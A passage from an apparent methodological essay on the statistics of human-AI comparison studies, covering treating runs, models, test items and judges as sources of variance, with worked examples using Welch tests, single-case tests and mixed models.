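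*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) used runs in this way, comparing 294 people from an earlier study with 420 sessions each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants learned that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They then estimated how likely each was to be the doctor. Claude put the probability at 100 percent in all 210 sessions in which it first had to estimate how often doctors and nurses perform surgery.

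Those 210 identical answers show that Claude rarely gives any other answer in this situation, not that 210 separate reasoners agree. If the sessions are independent, the true rate of other answers is probably below about 1.4 percent. Vitali and Banaji had planned t-tests, but some conditions had no variance, so they switched to tests based on ranks and found that both kinds of test led to the same conclusions. Rank tests avoid the assumption of normal data, but they still count each session as a unit. The evidence is therefore strong for these two models, but applying it to LLMs in general, as the title does, is a matter of judgement.

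### Unequal variances

The earlier mixed-model example with 20 people and 200 runs showed that it is risky to assume one shared variance when runs vary less than people. Whether this assumption understates or overstates the uncertainty in the comparison depends on which group is larger.

Carolus and colleagues had more people than sessions of any one chatbot. Because the variances differed, they used a Welch correction for their overall test of the five groups. However, the standard errors in their follow-up pairwise comparisons match those produced by a single pooled variance.

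| Comparison | Difference | Published standard error | Published t | Welch standard error | Welch t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 and people | 10.96 | 1.77 | 6.18 | 0.89 | 12.3 |
| ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.60 | 2.29 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Pooling the variance doubled the standard error for the comparison of ChatGPT 4 with people but didn't change the conclusion. For the comparison between the two versions of ChatGPT, it made the standard error seven times too large, because most of the pooled variance came from people, who aren't part of that comparison. The p-value for that comparison is about 0.10 with Welch's test and 0.79 with pooled variance, before any correction of the latter for multiple tests.

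With many runs and few people, pooling instead makes the standard error too small, as in the earlier example. If Carolus and colleagues had collected 500 sessions of ChatGPT 4 with the same small spread, a pooled test at the 5 percent level would have had a false positive rate of about 53 percent.

Welch's test solves the problem for a single model. Almost all of its standard error for ChatGPT 4 comes from the people (0.880 of 0.890). If every run gave the same score, the test would become a one-sample test of the 50 people against a fixed number.

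Small run-to-run variance also distorts effect sizes, as Lin warns in the workflow paper. ChatGPT 4's lead is 1.8 when divided by the human standard deviation, 2.5 when divided by the square root of the two groups' average variance, and 26 when divided by the standard deviation of the runs. Only the human standard deviation measures the lead against how much people differ, and it doesn't change if the researcher alters the temperature.

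### Models as replicates

For a claim about AI models in general, the earlier formula for the variance of a group mean applies with models in place of people and runs in place of answers. If K models each complete R runs, the variance of the AI mean is

ω²/K + ρ²/(KR)

where ω² is the variance between models' true averages and ρ² is the variance between runs of one model. For the four chatbots, ω² is about 90.5 and ρ² averages about 9.3. The correlation between two sessions of the same chatbot is therefore 90.5/(90.5 + 9.3), or 0.91, and ten sessions per chatbot give a design effect of 9.2. For a claim about chatbots in general, the 40 sessions carry about as much information as four or five independent ones.

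If each chatbot had completed 1,000 sessions instead of ten, the standard error of the human-AI difference would have fallen only from 4.86 to 4.84. With forty different chatbots and one session each, it would have been about 1.8, if they varied as much as these four.

The result for four chatbots also depends heavily on which four they are. Without Bard, t would be 6.5 and the p-value about 0.002. Dropping Bard after seeing its score would not be legitimate, but a researcher who had never included it would have reached the opposite conclusion.

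Larger studies also find big differences between models. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 LLMs for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times each on every model, then divided the variance in the results among its sources.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
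|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Models reacting differently to prompts | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 11% | 34% |

(The 11 percent for different reactions in the number of ideas is what remains after subtracting the other three shares.) In a study with one prompt, the differences between models include how each reacts to that prompt, so models would account for about 83 percent of the variance in originality and 65 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. With 100 runs from each of 12 models, the 1,200 runs would carry about as much information as 14 independent runs for originality and 18 for the number of ideas. Runs of the same model still vary enough that a single run can misrepresent the model, especially in how many ideas it gives.

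The data in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) can be used to test how much the choice of unit matters with more than a few models. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave 14 LLMs the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. Each model took it 100 times, and they converted every score to a percentile among 8,907 people. The average percentile was 60, significantly above the human midpoint of 50 (t = 14.48).

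That t value matches a test on 1,389 separately scored runs. A t-test on the 14 model averages, calculated from the published table, gives a t of about 1.8 with 13 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.09. The result is weaker because the averages vary widely between models, from the 23rd percentile for DeepSeek R1 Distill to the 82nd for Llama 3.3. Seven models were above the 50th percentile and seven below it, so a new model could easily fall on either side.

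A difference can remain significant when each model counts as one unit. On the Alternative Uses Task in the same study, all 14 models averaged between the 66th and 78th percentiles. The test on model averages gives t = 25 if the human benchmark is treated as exact. The benchmark came from only 151 people, which adds several percentile points of uncertainty, but the models' lead of 21 points is much larger. Because the models' averages are consistent, the result supports a claim about similar models.

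Few studies include enough models for a precise estimate of ω². Lin suggests about 20 models for a stable multilevel analysis, and advises treating results from fewer than five as describing only those models. These are rough guides, since four models that all scored far above people would be more persuasive than four with mixed results. But with four models the t-test has only about three degrees of freedom and relies heavily on the models' averages being normally distributed.

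Counting each model as one unit also assumes that the models are independent of one another, but two versions from one company may share training data and methods. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine LLMs seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models, and a classifier could identify the model from its answers 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. The two Claude models had nearly the same profile, but the two Gemini models were clearly different, so company names are an imperfect guide to which models are near-duplicates.

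Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) explicitly chose models as the units in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. People and LLMs judged whether patients who had smoked, drunk heavily or eaten badly were responsible for that behaviour. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They averaged across configurations because they wanted to find trends that hold for LLMs generally, and because individual models often gave the same answer in most trials. Their confidence intervals for LLMs reflect variation between models, not between sessions.

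On a five-point scale, people averaged 4.42 and the 19 configurations averaged 4.43. Treating each configuration as one unit suits the general question better than counting sessions would. But the same model with reasoning turned on and off does not count as two independent models, and all 12 models came from five families, so the intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about a new family. Wenger and Kenett addressed this problem in their creativity study by keeping one model per family, which left them with a much smaller sample.

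### When the study has only one model

If a study compares 50 people with many runs of one AI model and treats the model as a single cluster, that cluster adds nothing to the cluster-robust standard error, so the result is not cautious. This happens because the regression fits the AI's mean score exactly, which makes the residuals for its runs sum to zero.

For ChatGPT 4, the basic formula gives a standard error of 0.87 and a t of 12.6, slightly higher than the t of 12.3 from treating its ten runs as independent. The formula in effect treats the model's average as a known constant. That is nearly right for a claim about ChatGPT 4 itself, but a researcher who clusters by model presumably wants to allow for differences between models, and this standard error does not include them.

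MacKinnon and colleagues warn that when only one cluster is treated, the usual cluster-robust standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. If AI models vary as much as people do, the factor for a study of one model and n people is roughly √(n + 1), or about 7 with 50 people. A test of AI models in general would then give false positives about 78 percent of the time.

Econometricians meet the same problem when one state changes a law and the others don't. *Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) calculates that, in such a design, the treated state's variance would have to be 100 times smaller than that of the other states to bring the false positive rate of a 5 percent test down to 10 percent. By the same arithmetic, to reach that rate when comparing one AI model with 50 people, the variance between models would have to be about 120 times smaller than the variance between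 people. But the variance between the four chatbots' averages was 91, compared with 39 between people.

One model contains no information about how models differ, so any valid test has to assume something about those differences. In the method from Lau and Li (2025), *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, the analyst states how large the treated cluster's variance could be relative to the variances of some or all of the control clusters, and the method gives a threshold for t that is valid under that limit. It works with as few as two control clusters. The test in Hagemann (2020), *Inference with a single treated cluster*, rearranges weighted estimates from the clusters and allows for some clusters being much more variable than others.

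A simple version of this approach is to ask how much models could vary before a result stopped being significant. Let k be the variance between models divided by the variance between people. Then

t = (AI mean − human mean) / (s_H × √(k + 1/n_H))

For ChatGPT 4, t exceeds the 5 percent threshold only when k is below about 0.75. A researcher who had tested only ChatGPT 4 would therefore have had to assume that such chatbots vary less than people do to claim that they beat the average person. The estimate of k from all four chatbots is 2.4, but it is rough because it is based on only four averages.

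### One model as a single case among people

Neuropsychologists often need to decide whether one patient's score is abnormal. In 1998 Crawford and Howell proposed a test that compares a single score with a small control group. Setting k to 1 in the formula above gives their statistic:

t = (case − control mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the standard deviation of the n controls. The 1 under the root represents how much one individual varies, and the 1/n represents the uncertainty about the control mean. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of someone who experiences tastes in response to words and sounds, explains that this is an independent-samples t-test in which one group has a single member. That member adds nothing to the estimate of the variance, and the null hypothesis is that the score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores.

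Dividing the difference by the controls' standard deviation and looking up the result in a normal table would treat that standard deviation as exact. With ten controls, a difference with a p-value of 0.05 by this method has a p-value of about 0.09 in the single-case test. With 50 people the correction is small, changing the p-value for ChatGPT 4 from 0.08 to 0.09.

The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* notes that the single-case test is more conservative than a one-sample t-test, which treats the patient's score as a constant with no variance. The two results for ChatGPT 4 differ for the same reason. Its lead of 10.96 points is 12 times the uncertainty in the human average but only 1.7 times the typical distance between one person and that average. Recruiting more people would reduce the uncertainty in the average but not the spread of individual scores.

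*Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people who have difficulty recognising faces, explains that the test also estimates the share of the population that would score below the case. This estimate is often more informative than the p-value for a human-AI comparison. The next table gives both kinds of t for each chatbot, calculated from the published figures.

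| Chatbot | t against the average person (Welch) | t as a single case | Estimated share of people scoring lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | −6.3 | −1.49 | 7% |
| CopyAI | 4.2 | 1.14 | 87% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 11.1 | 1.65 | 95% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 12.3 | 1.74 | 96% |

All four chatbots differ significantly from the average person, but none is significantly unusual compared with individual people. ChatGPT 4 scores higher than an estimated 96 percent of people, so its p-value of 0.09 doesn't mean that it performs like a typical person.

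Even that estimate may understate the AI system's rank, because it assumes that human scores follow a normal curve. Such a curve would put about two of the 50 people above 24.2, but the highest human score was 24. When the sample is large enough, counting the people who score higher is safer than relying on the tail of a normal curve. With 50 people, a count of zero is still compatible with about 6 percent of the population scoring higher.

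The percentiles in the 2025 study by Haase and colleagues are counts of this kind. Every model beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Task, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the human top 10 percent. Shao and colleagues also placed each model within a human distribution, reporting standardized differences on five personality scales. The differences were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. They also varied from model to model, and a single average for all AI would have hidden that variation.

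A mixed model can reproduce the single-case test without the analyst intending it. Suppose n people and one AI model each give m answers, and the regression has a random intercept for every person and for the AI model, with one shared variance τ². The estimated difference has variance

(τ² + σ²/m) × (1 + 1/n)

The AI model is the only member of its group, so its average equals the group mean and provides no information about τ². The software must estimate the first bracket from the people alone. In balanced data, that estimate is s², the variance of the people's averages, as long as the estimated τ² is above zero. With n − 1 degrees of freedom, the result is exactly Crawford and Howell's test.

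If the data contain several runs, the labels in the unit column can change what the regression tests. In lme4, the right-hand side might be `group + (1 | unit)`. When every run has its own label, the regression compares this model's average with the human average. When all runs carry the model's name, they form one unit, and the regression tests whether the model lies outside the spread of people. When several models are labelled by name, it compares models in general with people, but the shared τ² still assumes that models vary as much as people do. For the four chatbots and 50 people, a pooled test on the averages gives t = 1.43 and p = 0.16, while Welch's test gives t = 0.98 and p = 0.4, because the people's smaller variance dominates the pooled estimate.

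More answers from a single case cannot settle whether it is unusual. *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* studied SF, a participant with damage to a brain region called the amygdala. It used single-case tests on average reaction times and then reanalysed SF's individual trials. Hundreds of trials can reliably show that SF reacts faster in one condition than in another, but only other people's results can show whether that pattern is rare. Likewise, thousands of runs of one LLM can establish how the model responds to two different prompts, but its place among people depends on how many people took the test and how much they differ.

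## Test questions as a second source of chance

A researcher who repeats a human-AI study will recruit new people and start new runs, and may also write new questions. A t-test on per-person averages accounts for the new people and runs but not for the new questions, because its standard error depends only on how much the averages differ within each group. Every person and run answered the same questions, so if three of the ten happen to suit AI, they raise every run's average by about the same amount and leave the spread within the group about the same. The standard error therefore doesn't reflect the chance that another ten questions would have suited people better.

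Such an analysis treats people and runs as random and items as fixed. A significant result supports the claim that AI would score higher again if other people and other runs answered the same ten items. A claim about grammar or moral judgement in general also needs evidence about how much the gap between AI and people varies from item to item.

### Clark's argument

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this problem widely known in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), nine years after Edmund Coleman had raised it. Psychologists would compare, say, 20 nouns with 20 verbs, test whether the difference was consistent across people, and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark objected that the words were a sample too. Two sets of 20 nouns would also give somewhat different results, because some words are longer or rarer than others. With enough participants, even this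 chance difference would become statistically significant.

Clark's remedy combines two tests. F₁ compares averages for each person, and F₂ compares averages for each word. With two conditions, each F is the square of a t. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Many researchers instead ran the two tests separately. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in which each test's false positive rate could reach ten times the intended rate or more in extreme cases. Min F′, by contrast, was very conservative when items varied little. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends multilevel models in place of all these procedures.

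Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, extended the argument from words to other stimuli. Social psychologists often show participants photographs of a few Black and a few White people and draw conclusions about reactions to race. The photographs are a sample of those the researchers could have used, so Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model with random terms for both participants and photographs.

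The correction can be large. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who looked at 20 faces and three geometric shapes. In the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the standard analysis gave a z (an estimate divided by its uncertainty) of 26 for faces against shapes and 3.3 for angry against fearful faces. Allowing for variation between pictures reduced these values to 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated responses hardly changed, but they became much less certain. In 63 of the 100 brain-imaging experiments that Westfall and colleagues reviewed, researchers used several stimuli and clearly needed to draw conclusions about others like them.

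### When the items are the whole test

The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012), about the paper by Judd and colleagues, points out that treating items as fixed is not always an error. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study of single-digit numbers that uses all of them, so there are no others to sample. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a model scored higher than the average candidate on this year's bar exam, or to a company that wants to automate 30 particular tasks. Allowing for other items would widen the confidence interval to account for questions or tasks that are not of interest.

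Another objection is that researchers seldom draw items at random. They write or pick them carefully, so it's hard to say which population the items represent. Westfall and colleagues reply that calling items random means only that other items could have served equally well. This reply is reasonable when the choice of items has nothing to do with the gap. But if test writers keep only the questions that existing models get wrong, the average gap is biased, and a random term for items will not remove the bias.

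A researcher can often tell whether a conclusion is only about the ten items tested by imagining that another laboratory writes ten new items and finds no gap between humans and AI systems. If that result would count against the conclusion, the conclusion is about more than the original ten items.

### A model for people and items

To allow for both sources of chance, the mixed model needs two more terms:

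score_ij = β0 + β1 × AI_i + θ_i + b_j + g_j × AI_i + ε_ij

b_j is how far people's scores on item j lie above or below their average over all items. g_j is how far the human-AI gap on item j lies above or below the average gap β1, and its variance is γ². Statisticians call the person and item terms crossed because every person answers every item. In lme4, the right-hand side of the model formula is `group + (1 | unit) + (1 + group | item)`, where `unit` labels the person or run.

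When everyone answers the same m items, b_j has the same effect on both group means and cancels from the difference. The g_j affect only the AI mean, so their average stays in the difference:

Var(difference) = 2 × (τ² + σ²/m)/n + γ²/m

The number of people, n, does not appear in the last term. Adding people and runs helps measure the gap on these m items more precisely, but provides no information about items the study left out.

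Suppose the item-specific gaps in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.5. With an average gap of 0.3, people would outscore AI on about 27 percent of such items. The items add 0.25/10 = 0.025 to the variance of the average gap, nearly as much as the 0.0325 from people and runs. The standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.24, and t falls from 1.66 to 1.25. With about 23 degrees of freedom by Satterthwaite's method, the p-value is 0.22 and the 95 percent confidence interval is −0.20 to 0.80.

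In the next table, the number of items stays at ten while the numbers of people and runs increase. The last column shows how often the t-test on averages would be significant if the average gap over all such items were zero.

| People; AI runs | Standard error for these ten items | Standard error for items like these | False positive rate for items like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20; 20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 14% |
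| 100; 100 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 1,000; 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 75% |

Adding participants makes the t-test more misleading as evidence about items in general. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues, the error of the standard analysis likewise grew with the number of participants, and it shrank with the number of stimuli.

The number of items also limits power. Even with unlimited people and runs, ten items would give a standard error of 0.158 and only about 40 percent power to detect a true average gap of 0.3. Reaching 80 percent would take at least 24 items. The earlier advice to spend money on more people rather than more answers from each therefore needs qualifying, because forty items with the original 20 people and 20 runs would give a standard error of 0.18, the same as ten items with 100 people and 100 runs.

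Using many items also helps in real data. In one task that Westfall and colleagues reanalysed, a program chose arithmetic problems for each participant from more than 7,000 candidates, but nearly everyone heard the same six stories. Allowing for variation between items reduced the average z by 4 percent for the arithmetic and by 45 percent for the stories.

### Why a random intercept for items is not enough

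Many analysts add only `(1 | item)` to the model. This allows some items to be harder than others but assumes that the human-AI gap is the same on all of them. In balanced data, the t for the group difference is then the same as in the t-test on averages (1.66 in the running example), as long as the estimated τ² is above zero. A paper can therefore report "crossed random effects for participants and items" without allowing the gap to vary across items, which is the variation that matters most to its conclusion.

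*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, may have run into this problem. The researchers tested whether the top-rated human reviewer's comments were more often factually correct than those of GPT-5.2. A comparison paired by paper gave p = 0.046, while a logistic mixed model of the individual comments gave p < 0.001. The researchers attribute the smaller p-value to the greater power of modelling comments directly. But their model had only a random intercept for each paper, so it assumed that the gap between reviewers, on the log-odds scale, was the same for every paper. If the gap varies, the model's p-value is too small and the paired comparison is more reliable.

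Estimating γ² requires a reasonable number of items. With ten, the estimate is rough and the software may return zero. A single item gives no estimate at all, just as testing one AI model gives no estimate of how much models differ. A study with a single scenario can show how people and AI respond to that scenario, but conclusions about other scenarios need other evidence.

### The benefit of giving everyone the same items

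Test questions can differ a great deal in difficulty. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the accuracy of AI systems in chatbots with their accuracy through a programming interface. It estimated a variance of 0.040 between questions and 0.004 between systems, or standard deviations of about 20 and 6 percentage points. If two systems answered different questions, an easier set could hide or reverse a real difference between them.

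When people and AI answer the same items, this shared difficulty cancels. If item averages have a variance of 0.25 in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between the groups, the gap has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, as before.

| Items | Standard error for items like these | t |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for people and a different ten for AI | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| The same ten for everyone | 0.24 | 1.25 |
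| A new ten for each pair of one person and one run | 0.18 | 1.63 |

Giving each person-run pair its own items keeps the benefit of pairing and spreads the comparison over 200 items. It requires no extra answers, but someone has to write the items.

If the two groups' items only partly overlap, the choice of which items to compare can change a result. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tested whether longer attempts are more often successful, measuring length as time for people and as the length of the written reasoning for models. On one set of relational reasoning problems, people had answered 86 items and models 58. When Wang analysed the models alone, their successful attempts were longer than their failures by 0.31 on a logarithmic scale. In a joint analysis with people on the 58 shared items, the models' successful attempts were shorter by 0.50.

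The joint analysis assumed that each item had the same effect on length for people and models. That shared effect comes mostly from the much larger human sample, so when an item is unusually hard for models, their failed attempts at it can also look long. Each model also made only five to eight errors. Wang reports both results and explains that the change comes from the comparison. The human-model difference in the joint analysis was significant, but its size depends on how the regression handles items that affect people and models differently.

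### How AI evaluation treats questions

Psychologists usually treat people as the sample and questions as fixed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller instead treats the questions in an AI test as draws from an imagined, infinite population of similar questions, and the models as fixed. The standard error of a model's score is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its scores across questions and n is the number of questions.

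The variance of that score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the part from the answers. In Miller's example of right-or-wrong questions, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the randomness but triples the variance between questions, which repeated answers cannot reduce.

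To compare two models, Miller takes the difference between their scores on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the models' scores vary equally, are correlated at 0.5 and contain no random noise, this pairing gives half the variance of treating the two sets of scores as unrelated. Related questions need the clustered version of the formula. For example, one mathematics test has 250 problems in several languages, making 2,500 questions. Clustering by problem raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

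An analyst can apply the paired formula to a human-AI study by averaging each item's scores over people and over runs. In the running example, the ten item gaps have a variance of 0.325, which gives t = 1.66 with 9 degrees of freedom and p = 0.13. By coincidence, the t-test on per-person averages also gives t = 1.66. Each test accounts for only one source of chance, the choice of items in the paired test and the choice of people in the per-person test. Clark's min F′ combines the two tests into a t of 1.18, slightly below the crossed model's 1.25 because min F′ counts the noise in individual answers twice.

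Mandujano Reyes connects Miller's formulas with mixed models. For two models, the F from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, with the question as the repeated unit, equals the square of Miller's paired t. The same analysis can compare any number of models. He compared six small language models on the same 1,497 questions. F was 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when the analysis accounted for question identity and 2.90 (p = 0.013) when it did not.

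His first mixed model had a random intercept only for the subject area of each question, and its standard error for the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130, close to the paired test's 0.0128. A random intercept is enough for questions in his data because each model answered each question once, so the item-specific gaps are part of the residual. In a human-AI study with 20 people and 20 runs per item, a model without a g_j term would in effect treat those gaps as noise in individual answers and average them away.

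In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The researchers applied their methods to 22 LLMs and three tests. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, based on the spread of question scores, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

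On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model also estimated how hard each question was for the LLMs. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and LLMs may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. If people and LLMs do find different questions difficult, γ² is large and the human-AI gap depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

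### 6,684 scenarios from 115 templates

*The Machine's Internal Clock* is a human-AI comparison that allows for variation both between people and between items. Bao and Srikumar studied five illusions about time, such as the tendency to feel that an empty evening lasts longer than a busy one. Participants read two short stories about events of equal length and chose the one that felt longer, either to the character or to themselves as readers. In a typical pair, Emily polishes silverware and irons tablecloths in one story, and lies on the floor watching a ceiling fan in the other.

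A program generated the pairs by filling in templates with different names, activities and settings. After filtering, 6,684 pairs from 115 templates remained, about 58 per template. Pairs from the same template share a plot and differ mainly in details, so they are far from independent. If answers to pairs from the same template had an intraclass correlation of only 0.10, the design effect would be about 6.7, and the 6,684 pairs would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

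Bao and Srikumar therefore clustered the standard errors of the LLM results by template, with a small-sample adjustment for illusions with few templates. For the human results, they fitted a logistic mixed model with crossed random intercepts for participant and template. Sixty people each answered 25 questions from a separate set of 250 hand-edited pairs. Their answers agreed significantly with the published illusions in seven of ten conditions (five illusions, each from two perspectives).

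The comparison between people and 14 LLMs used only these 250 pairs, because people had not seen the rest. Its mixed model had separate variances for people and LLMs, which avoids the pooling problem described earlier. It also had two random intercepts for each template, one for people and one for LLMs, which could be correlated. The difference between the two intercepts is how far the gap on that template departs from the average gap in its condition, so this model captures the same variation as one with b_j and g_j. Another random intercept for each combination of LLM and template accounted for an LLM responding differently to a particular template.

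On average, the rate at which LLMs chose the story that the psychological literature predicts was 0.17 higher than the rate for people (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.21). For the empty and busy evenings, judged from the character's perspective, the rates were 0.84 for LLMs and 0.70 for people. The gap was significant in seven of the ten conditions. Because the interval allows for differences between templates, it supports a claim about similar stories as well as the 250 in the study.

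The result still depends on the kinds of templates the researchers wrote. One of the five illusions is that emotionally charged events seem to last longer. LLMs showed it clearly when the story contained a surprising event or a demanding task, but stayed near chance when only the stakes differed. With more templates about stakes, the average effect for this illusion would have been smaller.

The filtering also favoured some templates over others, because it removed pairs whose wording had changed too much in length. It kept about 95 percent of the short stories but only 39 percent of the long ones. Clustering by template can't correct for that imbalance. The human-AI comparison largely avoids it, because 49 percent of the 250 hand-edited pairs are long.

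## When the same judges score human and AI work

In the comparisons so far, each person or run belonged to one group. Often, however, the people in the data are judges who each score both human and AI work. Clinicians might rate advice from colleagues and from a language model, or readers might guess whether a person or an AI wrote a poem. One judge's scores are still more alike than scores from different judges, but treating them as independent can now make a test too likely to miss a real difference, as well as too likely to find a false one.

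### Leniency and preference

A lenient judge gives high scores to everything. This raises the human mean and the AI mean by the same amount, so it cancels from the difference. But some judges also favour AI work more than others do, and that preference does not cancel. A model with both habits is

score_ij = β0 + β1 × AI_j + θ_i + d_i × AI_j + ε_ij

where i is the judge and j the piece of work. θ_i is the judge's leniency, with variance τ². d_i is how much more this judge favours AI work than the average judge does, with variance δ². If J judges each score k human works and k AI works,

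Var(difference) = (δ² + 2σ²/k) / J

The formula does not contain τ². The naive regression treats differences in leniency as noise, so if judges differ only in leniency, its standard error is too large. In the results of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) for people who rated human and AI advice, differences between raters account for 18 to 31 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the question. If the share is 25 percent, the naive regression's estimate of the variance of the difference is a third too large.

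Suppose 20 judges each score ten human works and ten AI works, with the variances from the running example (τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.75). The table shows approximate false positive rates for a nominal 5 percent test.

| Standard deviation of judges' preferences (δ) | Correct standard error | Naive regression | Mixed model with a random intercept for judge | Paired test on judges' differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
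| 0 | 0.087 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.103 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.141 | 14% | 21% | 5% |

In the middle row, the naive regression, which ignores judges, has the right false positive rate by luck. Its standard error wrongly includes variation in leniency and wrongly leaves out variation in preference, and these two errors cancel. The random-intercept model removes leniency but still leaves out preference, so its standard error is too small and it produces more false positives than the naive regression.

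Aarts and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2015 simulations, which used 10,000 data sets for each scenario. When clusters differed only in their average level, a t-test on all scores was less powerful than a mixed model, by about 25 percent with ten clusters, a small effect and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. When the effect varied between clusters, the false positive rate reached about 35 percent for the t-test on all scores and about 50 percent for the mixed model with only a random intercept.

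Ignoring even slight variation in the effect, with a variance of 0.025 against a within-cluster variance of 1, could raise the false positive rate to about 20 percent. The rate rises with the number of scores per judge, because the random-intercept model's standard error is too small by a factor of roughly √(1 + kδ²/(2σ²)), where k is the number of scores per judge in each condition, δ² is the variance of the effect across judges, and σ² is the within-judge variance. With 100 scores per condition, this formula gives false positive rates of 19 percent at an effect variance of 0.025 and 50 percent at 0.15, the largest value that Aarts and colleagues simulated.

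### Random slopes

To allow for judges differing in how much they prefer human or AI work, the mixed model needs a random slope for group as well as a random intercept for each judge. In lme4, the right-hand side of the formula would be `group + (1 + group | judge) + (1 | work)`. The last term allows some works to be better than others, and it needs only a random intercept because each work belongs to only one group.

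Random slopes involve the same trade-off between false positives and power as other random terms. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how listeners adapt to accents, notes that researchers disagree about how many random slopes to include. In a human-AI comparison, the slope for group should be included from the start because it directly affects the uncertainty of the main result. With few judges, a test of whether this slope improves the model could easily miss variation that matters.

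*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) makes the opposite choice, using a random-intercept model that it describes as "more conservative" than one with slopes. In the study, 100 participants each rated about 17 clinical case descriptions produced under three conditions. The model is simpler, but its test is less conservative if participants differ in which condition they prefer. With only about six ratings per person and condition, the error is likely to be smaller than in the worst of the simulations.

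If each judge gives only one score per condition, the random slope is unnecessary. Barr (2013) explains in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that the model then can't separate differences in the judges' preferences from random error. The residual contains both, so the random-intercept model has the right standard error and gives the same result as a paired test.

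### The paired test on each judge's difference

The paired test reaches the same goal with less machinery. For each judge, the analyst subtracts the average score for human work from the average score for AI work, and then tests whether the mean of these differences is zero:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √J)

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Subtraction removes each judge's leniency, and the spread of the differences includes variation in preference. In balanced data, this t equals the one from a mixed model with a random slope and no term for works, provided the estimated slope variance is above zero. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* used this test on clinicians' ratings. Each clinician rated five AI and five human responses to patients, and the researchers compared each clinician's two averages.

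Cluster-robust standard errors also work if the analyst clusters by judge. Each judge's contribution to the variance estimate is now the squared difference between two quantities, the judge's AI residual total divided by the number of AI scores and the judge's human residual total divided by the number of human scores. A lenient judge has positive residual totals for both AI and human work, which offset each other in the subtraction.

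All these methods need enough judges. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) had many cases but few judges. It compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists in hearing consultations with 58 simulated patients. Two of four blinded raters scored each consultation. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale, and a test paired by case gave p = 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰.

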